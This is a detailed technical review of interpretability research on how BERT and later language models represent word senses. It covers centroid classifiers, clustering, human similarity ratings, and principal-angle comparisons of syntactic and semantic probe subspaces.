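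BERT's advantage is in the rare senses. When Loureiro and colleagues averaged the F1 scores so that each sense of a word counted equally, the nearest-centroid method scored 96.4 and the classifier with fixed vectors scored 84.9. In an extreme case, "pitcher" had 6,403 training sentences for the baseball player and 18 for the container, and BERT-large's centroids still separated the two senses perfectly.

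The centroid method also needed little data. With 1% of the training sentences, its average score across senses fell only from 96.4 to 94.4, while the score for fine-tuning, which adjusts BERT's own weights for the task, fell from 95.1 to 74.2. On the rarest sense of each word, centroids scored 91.6 with 1% of the data and fine-tuning scored 52.1. Three examples per sense were enough for a competitive result, and further examples added little.

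Fine-tuning favours common senses because getting them right lowers the training loss most, whereas a sense's centroid doesn't depend on how often the other senses occur. If three uses are enough to locate a sense, its uses must lie fairly close together compared with the distance between senses. The overall accuracy alone doesn't establish this. But the method sometimes fails on easy words. For "yard", BERT-base's centroids were right 76.4% of the time, while always choosing the most common sense would have been right 84.7% of the time.

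### Finding the clusters without labels

All these classifiers use labels to separate one sense from another. If senses formed distinct clusters, an algorithm should be able to find them in unlabelled text. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tested this on nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor, keeping the natural mix of words with one sense and words with several. No unsupervised method, including clustering the vectors of BERT-like models, beat simply putting all uses of a word in one cluster.

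Their measure, B-cubed F, explains part of this result. For each use of a word, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense, and recall is the share of all uses with that sense that are in its cluster. If a word has nine uses in one sense and one in another, putting all ten in a single cluster gives an average precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, so F is 0.90. If an algorithm instead isolates the rare use correctly but splits the other nine into groups of five and four, precision rises to 1, but recall falls to 0.56 and F to 0.71.

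An algorithm that treated "in spring 2005" as a separate sense would lose points this way. The single-cluster rule is also hard to beat because many words in ordinary text have only one sense. Mosolova and colleagues' result therefore shows that the visible groups in a plot are an unreliable guide to how many senses a word has, but it doesn't mean that BERT's vectors lack sense information. Example sentences from Wiktionary improved the clustering, which suggests that finding the right divisions requires some outside information about senses.

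### Disambiguation in 2025 and 2026

Later systems have far surpassed the 2019 scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reviews results from 2025 in which GPT-4o scored 83.2 on a corrected version of the Raganato benchmark, about the same as the best specialised system in the comparison. On a sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25.

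Philippov and colleagues then had three lexicographers review suspicious items in the corrected benchmark, and changed 211 labels and removed 56 items as a result. They tested 57 newer models on the revised benchmark. The leading models scored about 95%, and the best scored 95.6%. These models chose from a list of WordNet senses, so the scores are upper limits on how well they would do without the list. The scores also don't show whether the models' internal vectors form clusters, since a model can answer correctly either way.

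Glite LENS is a closer comparison with the 2019 work. Philippov and colleagues trained this 298-million-parameter model to match words in context with dictionary definitions, and it scored 83.6 on the benchmark where Coenen and colleagues' centroids scored 71.1. Part of its success came from better training labels, which Philippov and colleagues produced by using large language models to relabel SemCor. Older systems also gained several points when retrained on the new labels. The 2019 centroids were averages of vectors grouped by the old labels, so some of their errors probably came from mistakes in SemCor.

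Some of the items that models get wrong may have no correct answer. On the hard items, the three lexicographers' agreement was 0.537, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging WordNet's closest senses raised both human agreement and model accuracy. Rare senses also remain difficult, at least for models up to about 2025. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites an overview by the linguist Roberto Navigli that reports persistent failures on rare senses, and *Inspicio* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from other studies.

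### A subspace for word senses?

Coenen and colleagues also asked whether sense information occupies a small part of the space. Their semantic probe is a matrix B, like the structural probe's, but trained on word senses. Its loss is roughly

(average cosine between uses with different senses) − (average cosine between uses with the same sense)

Training lowers the loss by turning vectors with the same sense towards one another and vectors with different senses away from one another. At first, B mostly moved senses that were already well separated further apart, which did not help classification. Coenen and colleagues therefore clamped the cosines to within 0.1 of the averages they had before training. For example, if same-sense pairs started at an average of 0.6, any cosine above 0.7 would count as 0.7, so raising it to 0.9 would not lower the loss.

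They trained B on words that had at least two senses with at least two uses each, which left 8,542 of SemCor's 33,362 senses. Then they repeated the nearest-centroid test on the mapped final-layer vectors of BERT-base. As a control, they used random matrices of the same shape:

| Dimensions kept | Trained map (%) | Random map (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
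| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

With 128 dimensions, the trained map does as well as the original vectors, which scored 71.1. Coenen and colleagues took this as evidence that sense information may lie in a lower-dimensional space. But a random map to 128 dimensions, which isn't trained to pick out meaning, loses only about 1.5 points.

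Random maps do well because they roughly preserve distances. Let R be a matrix with k rows whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For any vector x, the squared length ‖Rx‖² has mean ‖x‖² and standard deviation ‖x‖²√(2/k), by the same calculation as for the random branch embedding. The typical error in a squared distance is therefore 12.5% for 128 dimensions, 18% for 64 and 35% for 16.

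Suppose the nearest centroid is at a squared distance of 1 and the next nearest at 1.5. In 128 dimensions these distances become about 1 ± 0.13 and 1.5 ± 0.19, so their order will nearly always stay the same. In 16 dimensions they become 1 ± 0.35 and 1.5 ± 0.53, and the order will often change. The argument doesn't depend on where the sense information lies, so 128 random dimensions would be enough for most words even if that information were spread evenly over all 768.

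The evidence for special directions is therefore the gap between the trained and random maps, which grows as the number of dimensions shrinks. Training finds better directions than chance, but this is a much weaker result than finding a subspace that contains the sense information, because a map trained on sense labels could beat a random one just by discarding directions that carry irrelevant differences, such as a word's position in the sentence. The best trained map also scored only 0.4 points higher than the original vectors, a difference of about 30 of the 7,253 test words.

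At 16 dimensions, the trained map is barely better than always choosing the most common sense (64.8%), and the random map is worse. Both maps could still carry some information about word sense, because the centroids don't reflect how common each sense is.

The trained map helped more in BERT's earlier layers, so those layers must contain sense information that plain distances between vectors don't show. The rise in accuracy from layer to layer therefore comes partly from the information becoming more accessible, and does not measure how much of it each layer contains.

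### A few dominant dimensions

Cosines and distances can also mislead because some entries in BERT's vectors are much larger than the rest. In the "bark" example, the new use at (3, 2) has a cosine of 0.99 with the tree centroid and 0.87 with the dog centroid. Now add a large third entry that has nothing to do with meaning:

new use = (3, 2, 30), tree = (4, 2, 20), dog = (2, 4, 30)

The cosines become 0.995 with the tree and 0.997 with the dog, so the classifier would choose the wrong sense. All three vectors now point in nearly the same direction, like the vectors in the narrow cone that Ethayarajh found in BERT.

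Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that real vectors have this problem. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could measure each dimension's contribution. They then removed the dominant dimension, recomputed the cosines between random pairs of words, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. They did the same for distances, removing the dimension with the greatest variance. Results for three layers of BERT-base are:

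| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from one dimension | Variation in cosine explained without it | Variation in distance explained without the most variable dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.34 | 72% | 39% | 98% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 43% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 21% | 99% |

In layer 11, one of the 768 dimensions almost entirely determines the cosine between two random words. Distances are much less affected, except near the top of the network. A nearest-centroid test that uses distances in the final layer should therefore be fairly safe from this distortion, while cosines need more careful interpretation. The structural probe should also be safe, since its matrix can scale down the dominant dimensions.

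The dominant dimensions may affect comparisons between uses of one word less than the table suggests. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the input, and two mid-sentence uses of "bark" would differ little in either respect. This may be why Wiedemann and colleagues got good results with cosines from BERT's last four layers.

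The simplest correction is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates because of its scale. With raw cosines, BERT's upper layers matched human ratings of word similarity less well than its middle layers, but after standardisation they matched them about equally well. Removing the five most dominant dimensions also changed one of Ethayarajh's findings, because uses of the same word then remained clearly more alike than random pairs in every layer. The upper layers therefore keep more of a word's identity than the original cosines suggested.

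Ethayarajh's other main result is that one fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's context embeddings, but this figure seems too low. Under the paper's formula, the share can't be lower than the average cosine between the word's uses, provided the vectors have similar lengths. Uses of the same word are more alike than random pairs, whose average cosine is 0.37 in BERT's final layer, so the share should be well above 5%. The published figure may instead describe the variation left after subtracting the word's average vector. It is therefore weak evidence against the idea that BERT has a limited set of vectors for each word, although the failure to find senses without labels is also evidence against that idea.

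Standardising does not remove every distortion. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026), a review of how researchers use such vectors to measure meaning, cites evidence that word frequency, capital letters, punctuation and the division into word pieces also affect similarity. It describes the uses of a word as high-dimensional clouds rather than a few discrete sense prototypes. That description fits the success of the centroids, which need senses to differ only in average position, and the failure of clustering, which needs gaps between them.

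## Sense distances, changed contexts and human judgements

If context determines where a word's vector lies, misleading context should move the vector. Coenen and colleagues tested this by joining two sentences that use the same word in different senses. Other researchers have compared the distances between the vectors for a word's uses with people's judgements of how related those uses are.

### Joining two sentences

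Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 sentence pairs from SemCor. In one pair, a man "went" to London in the first sentence and "went prone on his stomach" in the second. WordNet lists these as two senses, moving from one place to another and entering a specified state. For each "went", the matching centroid is the average vector of its own sense, and the opposing centroid is the average vector of the other sense. The similarity ratio is

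(cosine with the matching centroid) / (cosine with the opposing centroid)

If the ratio is below 1, the word is closer to the wrong sense, and Coenen and colleagues counted it as misclassified. They measured the ratio for each sentence alone, then joined the two sentences with "and" and measured it again. These are the results for the final layer of BERT-base:

| | Sentence alone | Joined sentences |
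|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Misclassified | 2.43% | 8.23% |
| Average ratio after the semantic probe | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| Misclassified after the semantic probe | 2.27% | 7.31% |

The average ratio also fell at all the other layers. The semantic probe, the linear map trained to separate senses, raised the ratios but did little to prevent the drop. With or without it, joining the sentences removed about a third of the amount by which the ratio exceeded 1.

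The error rate of 2.43% is much lower than the roughly 29% in the previous section's nearest-centroid test, partly because only two senses compete here and each use under test is included in the centroid for its own sense. If a sense occurs only once in SemCor, its centroid is that one vector, and the cosine between the two is exactly 1. Adding text on any subject would then move the word's vector away from its centroid. Coenen and colleagues tried adding a random sentence and report in one line, without figures, that the ratios did not change, so this problem probably doesn't explain the drop.

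The random sentence's result, however, doesn't fit well with their suggestion that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors", because a random sentence should then matter too. Perhaps the effect comes from the repeated word. Two copies of "went" begin with the same word-piece vector, so attention might easily match one with the other. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) describes earlier work on left-to-right models that found attention heads that track previous occurrences of a word. Most other words in the added sentence may be too far away to have much effect. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) cites an estimate that BERT interprets a word using a window of about ten words.

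But the similarity ratio can't rule out absorption from all neighbours, because some movements don't change it. Suppose the matching centroid is (4, 2, 0), the opposing centroid is (2, 4, 0), and the word is at (3, 2, 0). The centroids have equal length, so the ratio is 16/14, or about 1.14. If a random sentence moves the word to (3, 2, 2), both cosines shrink in the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change. The word may have absorbed a good deal from the random sentence, in a direction unrelated to either sense.

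Two more controls would help. One would add a sentence that uses the word in the same sense, and the other would add a sentence on the opposing topic that doesn't contain the word. Coenen and colleagues reported neither, so their experiment supports a narrower claim, that adding a sentence which uses the word in another sense moves the word's vector towards that sense.

"Indiscriminately" also seems too strong a word for attention in general. Rivière and Trott found heads that, in phrases like "marinated lamb", attend mainly from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. One head in a model with 14 million parameters gave that word 76% of its attention on average. Disabling such heads made the model worse at separating senses, though in this small model the heads depended heavily on the position and part of speech of the word that settles the meaning.

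### Related and unrelated meanings

Linguists call a word a homonym if its meanings are unrelated, like the "bark" of a dog and of a tree, and a polyseme if they are related, like "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) cites estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonymous and as many as 84% are polysemous. A disambiguation score counts every wrong sense equally, although confusing the two senses of "chicken" is a much smaller mistake than confusing the two senses of "bark". Researchers can use human ratings of how related two senses are to test whether distances between vectors reflect this difference.

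Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, recruited 105 students and studied 32 words. The students saw a definition and an example sentence for each sense, and arranged the senses on a screen with related ones close together. Nair and colleagues compared the average arrangements with the cosine distances between BERT-base's sense centroids. The rank correlation was 0.565, against 0.062 for random arrangements. Homonymous senses were further apart than polysemous ones, both in the students' arrangements and in BERT.

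They also trained a classifier on each word's vectors and counted how often it mistook one sense for another. On the 20 words with enough data, these counts correlated at 0.649 with the students' judgements, compared with 0.518 for cosine. A classifier can ignore directions unrelated to sense, so it may well be a better guide than cosine. But the comparison seems uneven. The confidence interval for the higher figure implies that it was calculated from more than 400 values, while the 150 pairs of senses, counted in both directions, give only 300. The rest are probably senses paired with themselves, which would raise the correlation because they are easy for both the students and the classifier.

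Trott and Bergen controlled the sentences much more tightly. For each of 112 words, they wrote four sentences that usually differed in a single word. For "bat", one sentence was "He saw a fruit bat", and the others replaced "fruit" with "furry", "wooden" or "baseball". Seventy-seven participants from a student pool rated how related the word's two uses were in the resulting 672 sentence pairs, from 0 to 4. Cosine distance in BERT had a rank correlation of −0.58 with the average ratings (negative because distant uses should be less related). On average, a participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with everyone else's, so BERT fell well short of human agreement.

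The median rating was 4 for two uses of the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polyseme, and 0 for different senses of a homonym. BERT and ELMo placed uses of the same sense closer together than uses of different senses, but they hardly distinguished homonyms from polysemes. The distances from both models together explained 37% of the variation in ratings. The dictionary categories alone (same sense or not, homonym or polyseme) explained 66%, and adding the distances raised this to 71%. The vectors therefore hold some graded information that the categories lack, but they miss much of the contrast people draw between categories.

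Nair and colleagues found a clear difference between homonyms and polysemes, but Trott and Bergen didn't. Trott and Bergen suggest that the results differ because the studies used different kinds of sentences. In natural text, a passage about a fruit bat and one about a baseball bat differ in many words, whereas in "He saw a … bat" only one word indicates which bat is meant. Nair and colleagues also averaged many uses of each sense, which removes much of the variation between individual sentences. Some of the separation they found may therefore come from differences in topic.

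Haber and Poesio's *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) studied 28 nouns in short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". Some participants rated how similar the noun's meaning was in two sentences. Others judged how acceptable it was to combine the two, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and got wet from the rain". A few nouns also had an unrelated meaning, such as the "magazine" that stores ammunition.

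| Average, on a scale up to 1 | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: similarity of meaning | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| People: acceptability when combined | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| BERT-large: cosine similarity | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

BERT-large puts the three groups in the right order but within a narrow range. Its cosines correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.21 for a baseline that averages the sentence's word2vec vectors.

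Haber and Poesio found a correlation of only 0.21 for BERT-base in an earlier study with fewer words, compared with 0.64 in the new one. They give several reasons for the increase, including more data, cleaner ratings and the addition of homonyms. The homonyms could explain much of it, because a few pairs with very low ratings can produce a high correlation even when the related senses are poorly ordered. When they compared only the polysemous senses of each noun, the average correlation between BERT-large and human judgements was 0.49. That is still respectable, since the two kinds of human judgement had a correlation of only 0.54 with each other.

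Larger models match human judgements more closely. Rivière and Trott ran the noun sentences from RAW-C through Pythia, a family of left-to-right models trained on the same data. Cosine distances at the best layer explained 15% of the variation in human ratings for the model with 14 million parameters and 59.8% for the one with 6.9 billion, compared with a human level of 64%. The model figures are slightly inflated because Rivière and Trott used the same ratings to choose the best layer.

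### Clusters or a continuum

Dictionaries divide a word's uses into a fixed number of senses, but many psychologists think that meaning varies continuously with context. *Shades of meaning* (Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory in which each familiar meaning is a point in a space. The meanings of a homonym are far apart and those of a polyseme are close together, with no fixed boundary between the two types of word. Cevoli and colleagues found that BERT's vectors reflect differences between unambiguous, polysemous and homonymous words. This fits the theory but doesn't show whether there are gaps between a word's senses.

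Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, used SemCor to look for gaps in BERT's final layer. They reduced the number of dimensions in the vectors so that a classifier couldn't succeed merely because there were so many. For the two most common senses of three frequent words ("was", "one" and "is"), a linear classifier was right 80% of the time with 20 dimensions and 89% with 100. As in the nearest-centroid tests, the senses occupy different regions.

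Yenicelik and colleagues then gave the vectors, without the labels, to five clustering algorithms. With default settings, none would have found distinct clusters. After 300 rounds of tuning, the best result was 0.457 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with WordNet. They had wanted at least 0.7. They concluded that the regions run into one another without clear borders, and that syntax and sentiment help to shape them.

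The evidence about sentiment is thin. For "arms", the best algorithm put weapons in one cluster and split the remaining uses into three, which Yenicelik and colleagues describe as a person's arms in frightened, loving and confident contexts. But their example of the "confident" cluster is about a space shuttle's robotic arms, which looks more like a difference in meaning than in sentiment.

How well BERT's vectors separate senses also depends on the word. Nair and colleagues' classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.992 on homonymous pairs of senses but only 0.752 on polysemous pairs. When Haber and Poesio clustered the vectors from BERT-large, the ammunition "magazine" was clearly separate from the printed kind. Clustering also worked for "lunch" as food or event and for "lamb" as animal or meat, but it consistently failed for nouns like "beer", which can mean the drink or its container. The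 plot of "die" that Coenen and colleagues published was a favourable case because its three clusters have unrelated meanings. The senses of most polysemes are better described as overlapping regions than as clusters.

### Similar vectors, different predictions

All the comparisons with human ratings use cosine, on the assumption that a model represents two uses as different in meaning when their vectors point in different directions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tested this assumption layer by layer in three left-to-right models. It used roughly 250 sentence pairs per model, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". About a third involved related meanings, like the two kinds of "mouse".

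At each layer they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. They also used the logit lens, which feeds each vector directly into the model's output step, to see which next words it would predict at that point. They compared the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

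| Cosine distance | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, homonyms (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, homonyms (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, homonyms (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences (median) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, but the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2 Small, the average divergence for homonyms was 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. Words with related meanings showed the same pattern.

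Two vectors can be similar and still lead to different predictions. Suppose the vectors for two uses of "bank" are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The model scores a possible next word by the dot product with that word's output vector, which is (0, 3) for "flooded" and (0, −3) for "lent". The first use gives scores of 3 and −3, and the second gives −3 and 3. After the softmax, the first use makes "flooded" about 400 times as probable as "lent", and the second does the reverse. The large first entry, which both vectors share, dominates the cosine, as the dominant dimensions in BERT do, but it has no effect on the choice between these two words.

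Scott and colleagues confirmed that the late vectors still contain the difference by swapping them between sentences. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. This result is partly guaranteed, because a left-to-right model predicts the next word from the final vector at that position, so swapping that vector also swaps the prediction.

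The last row of the table is from a control in which Scott and colleagues measured the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller than for homonyms at every layer, so word order can't explain how large the homonym distances are. But the control distances also rose and then fell across the layers, which suggests that this pattern isn't specific to ambiguous words. It may occur for any word in two contexts.

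Some of the sentence pairs are also unsuitable for left-to-right models. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", so "pen" has the same vector in both. (Haber and Poesio left GPT-2 out of their results for this reason, because all their sentences began with "The" and the ambiguous noun.) Such pairs add a distance of zero at every layer, which lowers the averages but can't create a peak in the middle layers.

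A smaller distance in the late layers therefore doesn't mean that a model has lost the distinction between two senses. This might help explain why *Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between the similarity ratings that chat-style models gave for ambiguous words and the similarity of the models' own vectors. Scott and colleagues suggest using middle layers, or combining cosine with the model's predictions. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, however, the last layer matched human ratings best. A correlation depends on how distances vary from pair to pair, so it can stay high even when all the distances shrink.

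Scott and colleagues didn't test BERT, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens there. In a left-to-right model, the final vector for "bank" is used to predict the next word, whereas BERT's final vector is used to identify the word in its own position. That might also make the vectors for two uses of "bank" more similar again. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites evidence that BERT's early layers lose information about a word's identity as they add context, and that later layers recover it. Even so, Coenen and colleagues' sense classifier kept improving up to BERT's last layer, so any convergence didn't stop it from identifying senses by their nearest centroid. Their joined-sentence result probably holds too, because the ratio fell at every layer.

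## Do the syntactic and semantic subspaces overlap?

Coenen and colleagues proposed that BERT encodes grammar and meaning in "separate complementary subspaces" at right angles to each other. The success of the structural and semantic probes doesn't establish this, because both could be using many of the same directions. Testing the claim requires comparing the two subspaces directly, which Coenen and colleagues attempted in a short appendix.

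### The singular-value test

Any linear map amounts to a rotation, then a stretch by a separate factor along each axis, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the map's singular values. A probe with singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 depends strongly on one direction, less on a second, barely on a third and not at all on the rest of the space.

Coenen and colleagues computed the products AᵀB and ABᵀ, where A is the semantic probe and B is the structural probe, and plotted each product's singular values from largest to smallest. For both products, the values fell to zero faster than those of A or B alone. They took this as a sign that the two probes are orthogonal.

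But identical probes would pass the same test. If A and B are the same matrix, with singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, then the singular values of ABᵀ are the squares of those, 1, 0.25 and 0.01. They fall faster than the originals even though the subspaces overlap completely. Products of matrices tend to behave this way because multiplying small numbers gives even smaller ones.

Each entry of ABᵀ is the dot product of a row of A with a row of B, so if the two subspaces were orthogonal, every entry would be zero, and so would every singular value. Overlap is therefore better measured by how large the singular values are compared with those from unrelated probes than by how quickly they fall, which reveals very little.

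The other product has a further problem. Suppose A and B both read only the first entry of a vector, but A puts the result in the first place of its output and B puts it in the second. They read the same direction, yet AᵀB is zero. With probes applied as Bh, only ABᵀ compares the directions being read. (If the matrices are stored the other way round, the two products swap roles.)

### Principal angles and chance

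A sound comparison must first remove the probes' stretching. Replacing each probe's rows with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace does this, and gives two matrices, Q_A and Q_B. The singular values of Q_A Q_Bᵀ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces, so they lie between 0 and 1.

Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, defines the principal angles θ₁, θ₂, … between two subspaces. One can always choose perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂, … in one subspace and f₁, f₂, … in the other so that eᵢ·fⱼ is cos θᵢ when i = j and 0 otherwise. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest between directions perpendicular to both e₁ and f₁, and so on.

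The floor and the vertical axis have a single principal angle of 90°. The floor and a wall have two, 0° and 90°. The 0° angle comes from the line where they meet, and because they share that line, they are not orthogonal subspaces, even though they are perpendicular in the everyday sense. Adding up cos²θᵢ over the principal angles gives the overlap as a number of dimensions, which is 1 for the floor and the wall.

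Even unrelated subspaces overlap to some extent. The squared entries of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so for a random direction they average 1/d each. Its projection onto a subspace with a dimensions therefore has an average squared length of a/d. A random subspace with b dimensions contains b perpendicular unit vectors, each of which contributes a/d, so the expected overlap is

ab/d

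Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of BERT-base's 768-dimensional space would overlap by about 21 dimensions. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline for image-recognition networks. The overlaps it reports are small in absolute terms, but some are more than a thousand times the overlap expected by chance.

An overlap of 21 consists of many partial alignments, not 21 shared directions. Aubrun notes that independent random subspaces share no exact direction as long as their dimensions add up to no more than d. If each subspace takes up a fraction α of a large space, with α at most 1/2, Aubrun's formula puts the smallest angle between them near arccos(2√(α(1 − α))). For 128 dimensions out of 768, α is 1/6, so the smallest angle is about 42°, and the largest is close to 90°.

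Two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically within about 2° of a right angle, so a near-zero cosine between one syntactic and one semantic direction is expected by chance. Showing that BERT keeps grammar and meaning apart requires an overlap between whole subspaces that is clearly below the chance level of ab/d.

### Angles between separately trained probes

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) measured principal angles between linear probes for nine tasks, using BERT models saved at many points during training from five random starts. The probes for parts of speech and dependency relations used very similar subspaces. The probe for named entities overlapped with those for parts of speech and semantic tags (categories of word meaning), but less with the one for dependencies. The probe for a text's topic was more distinct.

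These patterns don't divide neatly into syntax and meaning. The subspaces for different tasks seem to overlap when the tasks can use the same facts about a word. Some of the pattern was present before training, when BERT's vectors were random mixtures of random word vectors, so part of the overlap must come from the tasks and the data. The pattern became stronger between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, then weakened towards the end of training at two million steps.

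For any one task, the subspaces from different random starts were more than 80° apart. This is expected because each network begins with its own random coordinates. Researchers therefore can't look for a syntactic subspace from one copy of BERT in another.

None of the nine tasks involved choosing a word's sense. Each probe also learned its own weighted average of BERT's layers, so the angles between subspaces weren't measured within a single layer.

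### One rotation for several tasks

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, designed a probe for comparing tasks within one layer. They started by splitting the structural probe's matrix into its three steps, B = UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and D holds the stretch factors. The final rotation, U, doesn't change any distance, so

d_B(i, j)² = ‖DVᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

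They then trained a single V for all tasks and gave each task its own list of stretch factors, which they call a scaling vector. A penalty in the loss keeps V close to a true rotation. Suppose the scaling vector after this rotation is (1, 0.5, 0) for syntax, (0, 0, 2) for meaning and (0.3, 0, 0) for word position. Syntax and meaning then use different dimensions, while syntax and position share the first one. In training, most stretch factors shrank almost to zero, which made it easy to count the dimensions each task used.

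The tasks were to predict distances and depths in four structures:

- the dependency tree
- WordNet's hierarchy of categories, in which "dog" comes under "animal"
- the order of words in the sentence
- a randomly generated tree, as a control

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the probe on each of BERT-large's 24 layers, using sentences from the English Web Treebank. Sharing one rotation among all the tasks reduced accuracy only a little. The best rank correlation for syntactic distance fell from 0.842 with a separate probe to 0.832 with the shared one, and for WordNet distance it fell from 0.803 to 0.792. UUAS fell somewhat more, from 82.5% to 79.0%.

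These are the overlaps at layer 16, for the distance tasks. The last column is ab/d with d = 1,024:

| Pair of tasks | Dimensions used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and WordNet | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Syntax and word position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| WordNet and word position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Syntax and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |
| WordNet and random trees | 131 and 262 | 19 | 34 |
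| Word position and random trees | 70 and 262 | 50 | 18 |

If each task's dimensions were chosen at random, the probability that the syntax and WordNet tasks would share none would be less than one in ten million. This is much better evidence for separation than the 2019 plots.

Syntax and word position share more than twice as many dimensions as expected by chance. Limisiewicz and Mareček point out that one can often guess dependency links from the relative positions of words. The overlap also fits Diego-Simón and colleagues' later finding that structural probes work best on words that are close together.

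The subspaces that encode WordNet distance and word position overlap about as much as unrelated subspaces would. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) cites earlier evidence that position and meaning are nearly orthogonal in trained transformers. The paper also introduces a small BERT-like model that reserves 48 dimensions for position and 720 for meaning, although the two still mix inside each layer. This model did about as well as ordinary versions on standard benchmarks, which shows that a model can work well with such a separation but doesn't show that BERT has one.

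The separation between syntax and WordNet also depends on the layer. It was complete at layers 6 and 16, weaker at layer 1, and almost gone at the top layer. This is a problem for the 2019 conjecture because Coenen and colleagues' published accuracies for their semantic probe came from BERT-base's final layer.

### What the zero leaves open

The WordNet task has little to do with word sense in context. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each word by its dictionary form and part of speech, so the noun "bark" has the same place in the hierarchy whether the sentence is about an oak or a dog. The task measures what kind of thing a word usually refers to, which depends largely on which word it is, so it can't show where BERT encodes the difference between the two senses of "bark".

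WordNet distances were also defined only between two nouns or two verbs. The difference between nouns and verbs helps predict syntax but not these distances, which may have made it easier for the two tasks to use separate dimensions.

Joint training could also favour disjoint dimensions. The shared rotation provides only perpendicular axes, so the method can record two directions only as identical or perpendicular. Suppose syntax is easiest to read along (1, 0) and meaning along (1, 1), which is 45° away. If (1, 0) is used for syntax, no axis points along (1, 1), and the best available axis for meaning may be (0, 1). The method would then count zero shared dimensions, even though the best directions for the two tasks are only 45° apart.

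Both correlations fell by only about 0.01 when the subspaces had to be perpendicular, so perpendicular subspaces serve the two tasks nearly as well as unrestricted ones. This supports the weaker claim that syntax and WordNet categories *can* be read from perpendicular subspaces.

Even this may be easy to achieve, because information about meaning seems to be spread across many dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested this with separately trained probes. Dropping a random half of the dimensions used for WordNet distance lowered its correlation only from 0.805 to 0.722. Doing the same for a word's position in the sentence lowered the correlation from 0.983 to 0.526. If meaning is spread this widely, reserving 126 dimensions for syntax would still leave plenty of information about it in the other 898. The syntactic dimensions might contain some too, but Limisiewicz and Mareček didn't report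 a test that predicted WordNet distances from those 126 alone.

However, nothing in the loss favors using different dimensions for different tasks. The method also doesn't separate every pair of tasks. Syntax and random trees overlap about as much as expected by chance, and syntax and WordNet overlap heavily at the top layer. Joint training alone therefore probably doesn't explain the zero overlap. But WordNet distance also shares fewer dimensions than expected with random trees, which have nothing to do with grammar, so some of the gap may come from how the WordNet task behaves in joint training with any other task.

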